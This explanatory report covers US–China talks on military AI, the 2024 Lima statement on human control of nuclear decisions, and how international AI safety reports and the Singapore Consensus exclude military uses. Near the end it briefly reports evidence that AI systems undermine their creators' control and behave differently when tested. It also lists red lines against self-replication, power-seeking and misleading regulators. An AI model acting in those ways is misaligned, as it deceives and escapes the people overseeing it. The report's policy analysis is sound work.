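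The first US–China government talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Expectations were low, at least in public. Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that an American official would not say whether nuclear weapons would have priority, and ruled out negotiating over US technology restrictions or working together on frontier research. Another official told reporters not to expect "any particular deliverables," according to The Washington Times (2024). Paul Scharre of CNAS thought human control over nuclear weapons was an obvious place to begin, calling it "a low bar to clear" for an agreement on military AI (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*).

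The two delegations were not well equipped for that subject, as neither list of participants includes a defense ministry. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign-affairs office.

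Neither government's summary of the meeting mentions nuclear weapons. The American summary records concern about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). In the Chinese summary, which Geopolitechs translated, China calls for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and protests against American restrictions on its AI industry.

Four participants later described a frustrating day to the Los Angeles Times. They said the Americans had arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an academic problem and soon turned to export controls. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) also quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who thought that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability.

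Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, gives a harsher account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He writes that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chips. But the list of delegations shows that China's science and industry ministries also took part. In Sullivan's milder view, the meeting produced no significant results, but both sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

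A week after the Geneva talks, RSIS (2024) predicted that the two governments could not fully separate AI from their other disputes. Within six months, they had nearly done so on nuclear decisions.

### The road to Lima

Between the Geneva talks and the Lima meeting, much of the contact went through Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. In Beijing in August 2024, Sullivan said he had met Wang four times since May 2023, according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). Neither government has published a record of how they arrived at the nuclear sentence.

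At a September summit in Seoul on military AI, about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a nonbinding "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the broad 2022 formula on human control. China did not adopt it, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*.

Two months after the Seoul summit, Xi accepted a shorter sentence in Lima. When a reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul, Sullivan answered, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," and referred further questions to the Chinese.

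China may not have changed its position much. The Seoul text covered every action critical to informing or executing a nuclear decision, which could restrict a country that was modernizing its warning systems, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. In Seoul, China would also have been one of many signatories to a text on "responsible" AI, a vocabulary that Zhao says it distrusts. In Lima it dealt with the United States alone and as an equal. Beijing has not explained its reasoning, so it is unclear how much each difference mattered.

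Russia was another obstacle, according to Sullivan (2026) in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would be visibly disagreeing with a close partner if it accepted the sentence. Sullivan writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, but in an interview, Amanpour and Company's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), he said it took nearly a year. The Woodside and Lima summits were a year and a day apart, so the talks probably began around the time of the Woodside summit.

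### The wording

Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). That sentence does not mention AI, but the sentences around it connect it to AI. The one before is about the risks of AI systems, and in the one after, the leaders stress the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner."

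The main Chinese readout is shorter than the American one. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the two side by side. The Chinese text includes the nuclear sentence, with "stressed" in place of "affirmed," but omits the need to address the risks of AI systems and the sentence on military AI, including the word "responsible." In the Chinese-language version, by the Xinhua reporters Han and Yang, the commitment to human control of nuclear decisions is the final clause of a sentence about AI governance and international cooperation. That version does not mention that Xi also urged caution with other military AI.

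China also published the missing parts. A foreign ministry spokesperson issued a longer account, available in English in the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). It mentions the risks of AI systems and the call for a "prudent and responsible attitude" toward military AI, and its wording on nuclear weapons is almost identical to the White House's. The two governments had evidently agreed on all three points, but Beijing gave the nuclear one more prominence.

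Sullivan called the result an agreement and said the American readout would present it as one, but the readout uses the weaker verb "affirmed." The presidents signed no joint document, and each government published its own summary. The statement has no definitions, no date of entry into force and no procedure for complaints or withdrawal. It is a political commitment, which either country could abandon without breaking international law. A binding promise was never likely, since Breaking Defense had found no sign before the Woodside summit that either country would accept legal limits on its use of AI, and had noted that a US president arguably could not make such a commitment without Congress.

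### How Sullivan explained it

At a briefing in Lima, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan how imminent the danger was. Sullivan said he did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He was more worried that, in the long term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might fail to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and a straightforward principle was a good place to start (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

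Sullivan hoped that the sentence would lead to further work on AI safety and nuclear risk reduction. He used "nuclear risk reduction" to mean practices that prevent mistakes and miscalculation, as opposed to arms control, which limits the number of weapons and where countries deploy them. He did not predict further steps and left China to decide whether to take them.

Most early coverage treated the sentence as a breakthrough. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that China had never made such a statement, and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called it "a big victory" for Biden. CEPA's *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Götterdämmerung* expressed surprise that the rivals were talking about such things at all, and inferred from Sullivan's briefing that their talks had been much deeper than outsiders had guessed. The briefing is weak evidence for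 that, because Sullivan described the outcome and his hopes for it but said almost nothing about what the negotiators had discussed.

Later descriptions have tended to make the commitment sound broader than it was. In 2026 the Times wrote that the two countries had agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Such an agreement would rule out AI in warning satellites and communications networks. Shanahan cites the Lima statement as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must not replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a launch, but the statement does not mention execution.

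### Reading the sentence against a nuclear decision

The difference between the 2022 paper and the 2024 statement is easiest to see step by step:

| Step or subject | US–British–French paper, 2022 | Biden–Xi statement, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and assessing an attack | Human control, where critical to the decision | Nothing |
| Advising the leader | Human control, where critical to the decision | Nothing |
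| Deciding to use nuclear weapons | Human control | Human control |
| Sending and carrying out the order | Human control, where critical to execution | Nothing |
| Delegation below the leader | Nothing | Nothing |
| Conventional autonomous weapons | Nothing | A general call for prudence with military AI |
| Verification | None | None |

According to Shanahan, American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and directing the forces to act. The 2024 statement concerns decisions, so either country could automate large parts of the other four functions without contradicting it.

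General Cotton of US Strategic Command described a policy of this kind to the Senate in March 2025. He testified that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while AI remained subordinate to human authority. Both parts are consistent with the Lima sentence, even if the acceleration left a president with less time to think.

"Human control over the decision" is also ambiguous. The Pentagon has long distinguished a weapon with a human "in the loop," which cannot attack a target until a person selects and authorizes it, from one with a human "on the loop," which acts by itself unless a person stops it. The Lima text uses neither phrase. Most people would take its wording to mean that a person makes the decision, but a government could claim that a leader who can veto a machine's decision also controls it, and the text doesn't contradict this. The US posture review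 of 2022, which promised a human "in the loop," is harder to read that way.

The sentence also does not specify which human must control the decision. A state that let officers, such as submarine captains, launch on their own authority after losing contact with the capital would still satisfy the wording.

The statement is harder to apply to advance orders. A leader might decide in peacetime that missiles should launch automatically if sensors detect nuclear explosions and the capital stops responding. A human would have made that decision, perhaps years before, and a machine would judge whether the conditions had been met. Whether this counts as human control depends on whether "the decision to use" means the standing order or the moment of launch. The presidents did not publicly settle this question.

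The statement's sentence on nuclear decisions does not cover conventional weapons. The sentence about prudence does, but it forbids nothing. Even the ban that newspapers had expected at Woodside might have changed little, because China defines autonomous weapons unusually narrowly. Its definition covers only systems that have no human oversight and that nobody can switch off once they are running, which few armed forces would want.

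No one can check compliance from outside. Sullivan notes that counting missiles, which inspectors and satellites can see, is far easier than counting algorithms or determining everything an algorithm can do. To test the Lima commitment, an inspector would also need to see the software and procedures through which a leader gives the order to use nuclear weapons, which are among each state's most closely guarded secrets. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found that the main nuclear states had no agreed definitions of human control and were not holding talks on how to implement it.

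Some specialists therefore consider the whole nuclear system. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), in the Texas National Security Review, offers five principles for using AI across weapons, delivery systems and command infrastructure. One is meaningful human control in nuclear decision-making "processes," a word that covers preparing a decision as well as making it.

### A false alarm under human control

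A calculation shows why the preparation matters. Suppose that warning software checks its sensors at regular intervals, detects 99% of real attacks, and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 checks when there is no attack. Suppose also that, before any given check, the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 10 million. These figures are illustrative, since the real ones are secret.

Over 10 million checks, one would expect a single attack, which the software would very probably detect. The other 9,999,999 checks would produce about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm is therefore real only about once in 1,000 times. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

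(0.99 × 0.0000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.0001 × 0.9999999) ≈ 0.001

If the software ran one check a minute, it would raise a false alarm about once a week. The assumed chance of attack would mean one nuclear attack every 19 years, which is far more frequent than the historical record. With a more realistic figure, an alarm would be even less likely to be real.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

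| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 1,000 |
| The software detects every attack | Still about 1 in 1,000 |
| False alarms become ten times rarer | About 1 in 100 |
| The chance of attack rises to 1 in 10,000 per check | About 1 in 2 |
| A second, independent system of equal quality also raises the alarm | About 9 in 10 |

Better detection barely helps, because nothing is happening during the vast majority of checks, and these produce nearly all the alarms. The political situation makes an enormous difference. If the software checks once a minute, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack at each check means that one is likely within about a week. In such a crisis, the same alarm from the same software is several hundred times more credible. The software cannot account for this unless it also has a good estimate of how likely war is.

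The last row assumes that the two systems are independent. If each is wrong once in 10,000 checks, both would then be wrong in the same check once in 100 million. If a single fault in shared software could set off both alarms, the chance that the attack was real would fall back toward 1 in 1,000.

Suppose a leader has ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and an adviser reports that the system catches 99% of attacks. The leader could easily take this to mean that an attack is 99% certain, and order retaliation. The order would comply with the Lima sentence, because a human controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it would start a nuclear war over an alarm that was almost certainly false.

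The commitment rules out a machine with authority to launch on its own alarm. With the numbers in this example, such a machine would launch by mistake about 1,000 times for each real attack. A person can at least ask whether there is a crisis, whether one missile or five hundred are on their way, and whether the two alarms came from the same software. Experiments could test how often leaders under pressure would ask these questions and overrule the machine.

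### Breakthrough or cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or breaking it. Listeners learn little from it, because a government that meant to break its word would make the same statement. The Lima statement seems to fit this definition. Sullivan said that nobody was about to give nuclear weapons to AI, so neither country had to cancel anything. The two countries also had no way to catch each other cheating. A year earlier, Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, had described the idea as "the lowest-hanging fruit," something that even the craziest dictator could probably accept.

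Sullivan writes in reply that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit," because it is inherently skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk. The record of the preceding year partly supports him. China had not replied to an offer of launch notifications, which would also have required little of it, and had not endorsed the Seoul text. If China refuses easy commitments as readily as demanding ones, its acceptance of one reveals something about its intentions. Accepting this one may also have hurt its relations with Moscow, but the main source for that is Sullivan, who helped negotiate the sentence and has reason to present it as hard-won.

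The long negotiation can also support the opposite conclusion. If two governments need a year to agree not to do something that neither wanted to do, they may need far longer to agree on a commitment that would change their plans. The delay also does not prove that either government gave anything up by agreeing. Chinese officials may have had no objection to the wording and been waiting for a summit or for progress on export controls.

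McGuire accepts that the sentence was "sensible and important" but doubts that anything can follow from it. He argues that nuclear launch is "likely a class of one" because there is no other military capability in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. Cyber operations seem to support his argument, because Sisson's rule that only humans may start an attack on nuclear command would slow down software that both armed forces want to be fast. But countries can sometimes limit their use of AI without giving it up. The United States had already promised, with Britain and France, to keep humans involved in the actions that inform a nuclear decision, while still planning to use AI in them. China could make the same promise and keep its new warning systems if people checked the results.

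A better argument for the commitment's importance is that the two leaders made it themselves. Chinese officials have little freedom to improvise on security matters. Once Xi had endorsed human control, Chinese diplomats and scholars could quote him, and Jiang and others could propose that the leaders reaffirm or extend an existing position. A promise that nobody enforces can also be useful when both sides want the same outcome, as when two drivers agree to keep to the right. Neither government wants the other's machines to start a war by accident, so each has some reason to keep its word. That reason weakens if one suspects that the other has automated its response. Shanahan warns that the mere perception of such a change could be destabilizing, and the Lima sentence gives neither government a way to show that it has not made one.

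The commitment also depended heavily on Biden and Xi personally, and Biden had nine weeks left in office. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would carry it out, he replied, "No, obviously not." Sullivan told the Times that he advised Trump's incoming team to continue the AI dialogue, but that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it."

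## The Singapore Consensus and the international AI safety reports

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented interim results in May 2024, the month when American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva. Scientists from both countries took part, and thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated advisers, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department. The report's 75 experts surveyed dangers from financial fraud to the loss of human control over AI, but left out military uses.

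It did so through a scope clause, which states what a document covers and what it leaves out. Experts apply this clause before they compare risks, so they don't review the evidence on an excluded subject or rank it, however dangerous it may be. Its absence from the final list therefore doesn't mean that the experts considered it and found it minor.

A scope clause can exclude a subject by type of AI, research, or risk, or by the setting in which people use the technology. The main scientific documents combine these limits differently. Some military subjects fall outside several of these limits, while a few remain in scope more or less by accident.

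### The clause in the international reports

Bengio's group limited itself to general-purpose AI, which can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. Narrow AI does one task or a few similar ones. The introduction treats military applications, such as lethal autonomous weapons, as a use of narrow AI and says that such topics "are covered in other fora and are outside the scope." Bengio said the group focused on general-purpose AI partly because it had little time to write.

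The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the full version that 96 experts produced the following January, keeps the clause almost word for word but omits the explanation about time. Its stated reasons for the focus are that general-purpose AI is progressing rapidly and that researchers understand little about its risks.

Some military AI falls within the report's scope, because its definition of general-purpose AI still covers a model after someone adapts it to a narrower set of tasks. A language model that an army has adapted to summarize intelligence would qualify. Yet no risk category deals with such uses. The summary's examples of unreliable AI involve people asking for medical or legal advice, and none involves a commander asking about an enemy. The category closest to conflict between states is cyberattacks, where the experts note that state-sponsored groups are exploring AI to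 survey their targets.

The reference to "other fora" fits autonomous weapons, which governments have long discussed at the United Nations, but the Arms Control Association found that the main nuclear states have no such talks on human control of nuclear decisions. Secrecy does not explain the omission either, because the experts include biological and chemical weapons while acknowledging that much of the relevant research is classified.

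In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the second edition to "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities." They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Eight chapters on risks remain:

- criminal uses of AI-generated content
- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- unreliable systems
- loss of control
- effects on the labor market
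- risks to human autonomy

None of the eight chapters is devoted to armed forces. An AI adviser in a nuclear command center would still seem to qualify as an emerging risk, and it could belong under either reliability or human autonomy.

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, many of them at American institutions. It is less clear whether the US government took part. Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries that nominated advisers, including China. The list is the same as in 2024, except that the United States is missing.

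### The Singapore Consensus

The scientists who met in Singapore in April 2025 took their definition of general-purpose AI from the international report. More than 100 participants from 11 countries gave feedback on *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which focuses primarily on such systems and covers only technical safety research, "excluding AI policy research." The 2026 edition keeps both limits and explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

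The Singapore Consensus leaves out more of the military agenda by excluding policy than by excluding narrow AI. The Lima statement is a policy, as are Jiang's hotline, Sisson's rule on cyberattacks and most of the other proposals from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. A scientist in Singapore could have suggested research into whether officers notice an AI system's mistakes, but a rule that officers must make the decision would have been out of scope.

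The 2026 edition groups its research priorities under seven headings for policymakers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, models that anyone can download, and loss of control.

The same people worked on several of these documents. Bengio chaired the international reports and helped plan both Singapore editions. Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the interim report, and Stephen Casper, one of its writers, helped draft both Singapore editions. The shared gap is therefore weaker evidence of what scientists think about military AI than if the documents had come from independent groups.

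The main text of the 2025 edition never mentions armed forces or autonomous weapons. The word "nuclear" appears in discussions of dangerous knowledge that a model might have, in comparisons of AI with reactors and other high-risk technologies, and in a quoted statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But *The Singapore Consensus* also calls for ways to measure how far a system is "under the meaningful control of human operators," which is of military interest. Jiang and others want governments to define meaningful human control.

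The 2026 edition recommends testing whether general-purpose vision models could enable many people to misuse autonomous drones. This is close to the autonomous weapons that diplomats discuss, but the concern is how widely the capability might spread, and the passage does not single out armies.

Both editions also recommend research on verification hardware, meaning chips or other devices that might show what a data center is running. Companies, or even states, could then prove they were keeping a commitment without revealing their secrets. Arms control would need something similar. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, no reliable mechanism of this kind existed in early 2025. Even a working mechanism might reveal little about nuclear command, because it could confirm how much computing power a laboratory had used without showing who gives a launch order.

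### An explicit exclusion from Beijing

The World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026. The project's leaders included Zeng Yi, China's nominee in 2024, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions, and the wider group of contributors included people from Britain, France, Germany, Brazil and Sri Lanka. The report assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI, but gives no total for the authors' countries.

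The report says that military applications "are an important part of AI safety governance" but that it "does not examine frontier AI in military settings." It attributes the omission to its research focus, which explains very little because that focus was itself a choice.

They probably needed an explicit exclusion because they define frontier AI broadly. Their definition includes specialized models at the frontier of capability, along with robots and vehicles built on them, so without the exclusion it could cover a combat drone. The international reports exclude narrow AI, which already leaves out many such weapons.

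The World Internet Conference sets priorities according to the type of harm. It recommends responding promptly to frequent harms that spread quickly and monitoring harms that build up slowly. If the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set limits in advance, and keep the option of human takeover or shutdown. The risk of a false warning leading to a nuclear launch would clearly require these last precautions.

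The scope clause excludes that danger from all five of the report's risk areas: crime and misuse, false information, failures of critical systems, effects on thinking and society, and catastrophic risks such as loss of control. It also limits the five joint actions that follow, which cover safety evaluation, verification, incident reporting, agents and open models, and help for countries with less capacity. Several of these actions would suit armed forces, but they would have little existing practice to build on. Even for civilian AI, fewer than 30% of the 24 countries have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

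Different clauses exclude the same subject for different reasons, as four examples show:

| Subject | Singapore, 2025 and 2026 | *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | World Internet Conference, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that recognizes missile launches | Out, as narrow AI | Out, as narrow AI | Out, as military |
| A language model that advises commanders | Research on its reliability fits | Fits the definition, but no risk category deals with it | Out, as military |
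| A promise that humans will decide on nuclear use | Out, as policy | Out, because the report does not comment on policies | Out, as military |
| Civilian misuse of drones that run on general-purpose AI | In, since 2026 | Fits the definition | Fits the definition |

### The test of mutual interest

The Singapore Consensus looks for areas of mutual interest, where competitors lose little by sharing. It compares this with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards.

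On the risks of cooperation, they cite *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Its 22 authors include Bengio, and none lists a Chinese institution. The paper identifies four dangers for a country that works with a rival on AI safety. The research might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than the country itself. It might reveal secrets about other technology, such as weaknesses in a communications network. It might also give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

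Bucknall and colleagues apply these four questions to four fields. They find the fewest obstacles in verification (checking claims about AI systems or data centers) and in shared protocols. A method for confirming how much computing power someone used to train a model probably doesn't improve the model. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know, although governments may try to shape it to favor their own companies.

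Sharing infrastructure is harder because a computing cluster built for safety research can also train dangerous systems. Joint evaluation is harder too, because testers look for ways to bring out a model's full abilities, and a rival could use the techniques it learns to improve its own systems. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks.

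Verification has weaknesses too. Inspectors in a data center could learn about its security systems, and a country that helped develop the verification tools could hide a flaw that would let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools openly and paying people to find flaws in them.

The paper assesses only risks, not benefits, so a field could rate well and still be of little use. Both Singapore documents also go slightly beyond the paper: they cite it when naming certain risk evaluations as areas of mutual interest, although Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluation one of the harder fields for cooperation.

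Many of the paper's historical examples are military. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. The two countries later worked together on methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory, with sensors of an agreed resolution.

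The paper also cites the Lima statement, which it describes too broadly as an agreement to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command. But it assesses only technical AI safety and governance, and none of its four fields is specifically military.

One reason may be that civilian researchers already work together. American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most such papers have no foreign co-author. Bucknall and colleagues found much less cooperation between the two governments.

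### One civilian topic and one military topic

The same four questions can be asked about a military subject. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a civilian topic for cooperation: a common definition of an AI incident and a standard form for reporting one. In a hypothetical military case, American and Chinese engineers would test their missile-warning software together. More modestly, they could agree on principles for such tests without exchanging any data.

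| Danger | Civilian incident reports | Joint tests of warning software | Shared principles for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances dangerous capabilities | Very little | Somewhat, if tracking of missiles improves | Little |
| Helps the rival more | Little | Probably, if its software is worse | Possibly, but fewer false alarms help both |
| Reveals secrets | Little, if sensitive cases stay out | Severely, including what the sensors miss | Little, if no data change hands |
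| Allows the rival to do harm | Little | Severely, by showing how to hide or fake a launch | Little |

These are judgments, but the differences are large. The civilian topic passes easily, while joint tests fail, mainly because the errors a country's software makes are among its most valuable secrets. If China learned which launches American software tends to miss, the United States would have good reason to fear an attack designed to look like those launches.

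Shared principles work much better. One might be that two alarms count as independent only if they come from different software. Kahl's proposed exchange of testing principles is similar. As with permissive action links, each country would want its rival to have a safer system, since a false alarm on either side could kill people on both.

Such principles would also be a "no-regrets" measure in Kahl's sense, because a country that followed them would reduce its own false alarms even if its rival cheated.

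The test therefore rules out certain ways of sharing, some of which would also be risky in civilian research, rather than military topics as a class. In the Singapore documents, the limits on policy and on narrow AI exclude most military topics before anyone asks whether rivals could safely work on them.

### The mandate of the UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set a similar boundary for its own scientific assessment by limiting the mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to the non-military domain. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

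The panel has 40 members and presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, list its seven subject areas, which range from the economy to human rights and child safety. One combines security with systems and the environment, but none is devoted to armed forces. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicize the panel's evidence.

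UN Secretary-General António Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the Geneva meeting. Officials can apparently raise military AI at such meetings, but they cannot expect the panel to supply evidence about it.

The 2025 international report left military AI to "other fora." In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues name the UN panel as one of the bodies that consider broader concerns. Autonomous weapons at least have separate UN talks. A government looking for a shared account of the evidence on AI in nuclear command would not find one in the international report or the UN panel's work.

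This may affect what officials regard as agreed. Participants in a July 2026 discussion, summarized by Tanner and colleagues, thought that views of AI risk were converging across international meetings. They attributed this partly to issues that both the international report and the UN panel cover, including jobs, biological threats, individual autonomy, deepfakes and cyberattacks. An issue that both leave out is unlikely to become part of that consensus.

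### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The scientists could more easily treat military AI as a separate subject when armed forces mostly used specialized systems. Armed forces now want the same general-purpose models as everyone else, and this has led to a legal dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude.

Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the conflict.

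In September 2026, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

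Tanner and colleagues report that, in a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered an end to contracts with any AI company that repeatedly limits how the government uses its products. He also ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

The type of AI is no longer a good guide to whether a use is military. Claude is a general-purpose model, and the *International AI Safety Report* uses an earlier version as an example of one. The report's risk categories would cover Claude's mistakes when it gives legal advice. The report has no category for an officer asking Claude which building to attack, though the danger might be far greater.

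### Civilian safety methods in military systems

One defense of the scientists' choice is that research into reliability and oversight helps wherever people use a model, which is true of much of it. Military officers and doctors both need to know whether a system will perform as well in unfamiliar conditions as it did in tests, and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. The 2026 Singapore edition treats the second problem as a priority.

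Research on how AI systems interact could be equally useful. *The Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. In Jiang's scenario, two countries' automated cyber defenses similarly trigger each other, although each might work properly alone. A supplement to the 2026 edition recommends giving AI agents only the access they need ("least privilege"). Defensive software without permission to leave its own network could not start that chain of events.

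The work on human oversight may be the most relevant to nuclear command. The Singapore Consensus notes that people's speed, expertise and attention limit which systems they can control. It cites Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics (the study of control and feedback) that a controller generally has to be at least as complex as the system it controls.

An officer with ten seconds to veto a recommendation based on thousands of sensor readings cannot evaluate something that complex in time, so the decision would have to be simpler or the officer would need longer to make it. If researchers could measure these limits, the two governments could define meaningful control more precisely.

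Other civilian methods depend on access that a military customer may refuse. The scientists recommend that providers monitor their users for misuse, filter harmful outputs and keep a way to shut systems down. The Pentagon regards a company with that kind of influence as a threat, and so far the appeals court has agreed. Armed forces could operate the safeguards themselves, but then they would also decide when their own use of the model was dangerous.

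Nuclear warning systems are also harder to test. For civilian products, the scientists propose starting with small, controlled trials and gradually expanding them, as with new drugs. A warning system cannot be gradually exposed to real nuclear attacks. If governments shared records of failures, as aircraft manufacturers do, they would reveal weaknesses that an enemy might exploit.

Even if the research succeeds, a well-tested model may deepen the automation bias that Shanahan warns about. Both Singapore editions leave out policy, including the question of how much commanders should let such a model do.

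## Scientists' red lines that omit nuclear command and those that name it

The Singapore scientists left out promises about nuclear launch partly because they had decided not to address policy. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, have no such limit. Since 2023 the participants have asked governments to register powerful models, require audits of developers and create international institutions, but they have asked for nothing on nuclear command. Several of them later signed a public appeal whose organizers list AI control of nuclear launch as their first example of a use governments could ban.

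Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first meeting. According to IDAIS, the Safe AI Forum supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

### Four statements with no military item

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. Its statement (IDAIS, 2023) distinguished people who misuse AI from future systems that might escape human control. It mentioned weapons once, in a warning that AI may soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. The scientists also recommended requiring registration to create, sell or use models above a certain level of capability. Taken literally, that would include use by a defense ministry.

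The World Internet Conference explicitly excluded military AI, but the scientists' Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements have no clause defining their scope. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the signatories meant to cover armed forces or did not consider them.

The Beijing meeting in March 2024 produced the best-known text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It proposes five limits:

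- No AI system should copy or improve itself, or create others of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help.
- No AI system should act to unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
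- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The Beijing text mentions nuclear war only when citing Cold War cooperation as a precedent. The scientists recall that coordination between researchers and governments helped avert a "thermonuclear catastrophe", and they call for similar coordination on AI.

The scientists described the Beijing list as incomplete and promised to build on it at later meetings. Six months later in Venice, they asked developers to show that their systems would not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing, and called for more scientific consensus on red lines, but added no new ones. Their proposals in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) covered emergency planning, research on verification, and "safety cases," quantitative arguments that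 a system is safe enough to release.

The Venice statement comes closest to a military item when it suggests that monitoring could include reports on "the integration of AI in critical systems." Nuclear command is surely a critical system, but the scientists give no examples, and the suggestion is part of a plan for monitoring commercial and other advanced models after deployment. The subject was getting international attention at the time, as about 60 countries endorsed human control of nuclear decisions in Seoul that same month.

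The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was mainly about deception. According to the summary in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the scientists had growing evidence that AI systems can undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and sometimes do. They recommended mandatory safety evaluations, systems designed to be safe from the start, and verifiable global red lines for actions that AI must never take. The summary does not mention nuclear command or any other military subject, although Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over nuclear decisions eight months earlier.

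### The Global Call and its examples

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, published an open letter at the start of the UN General Assembly. The Jakarta Post's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines'* (2025) reported that the group included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, now includes more than 300 individuals and 90 organizations. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it.

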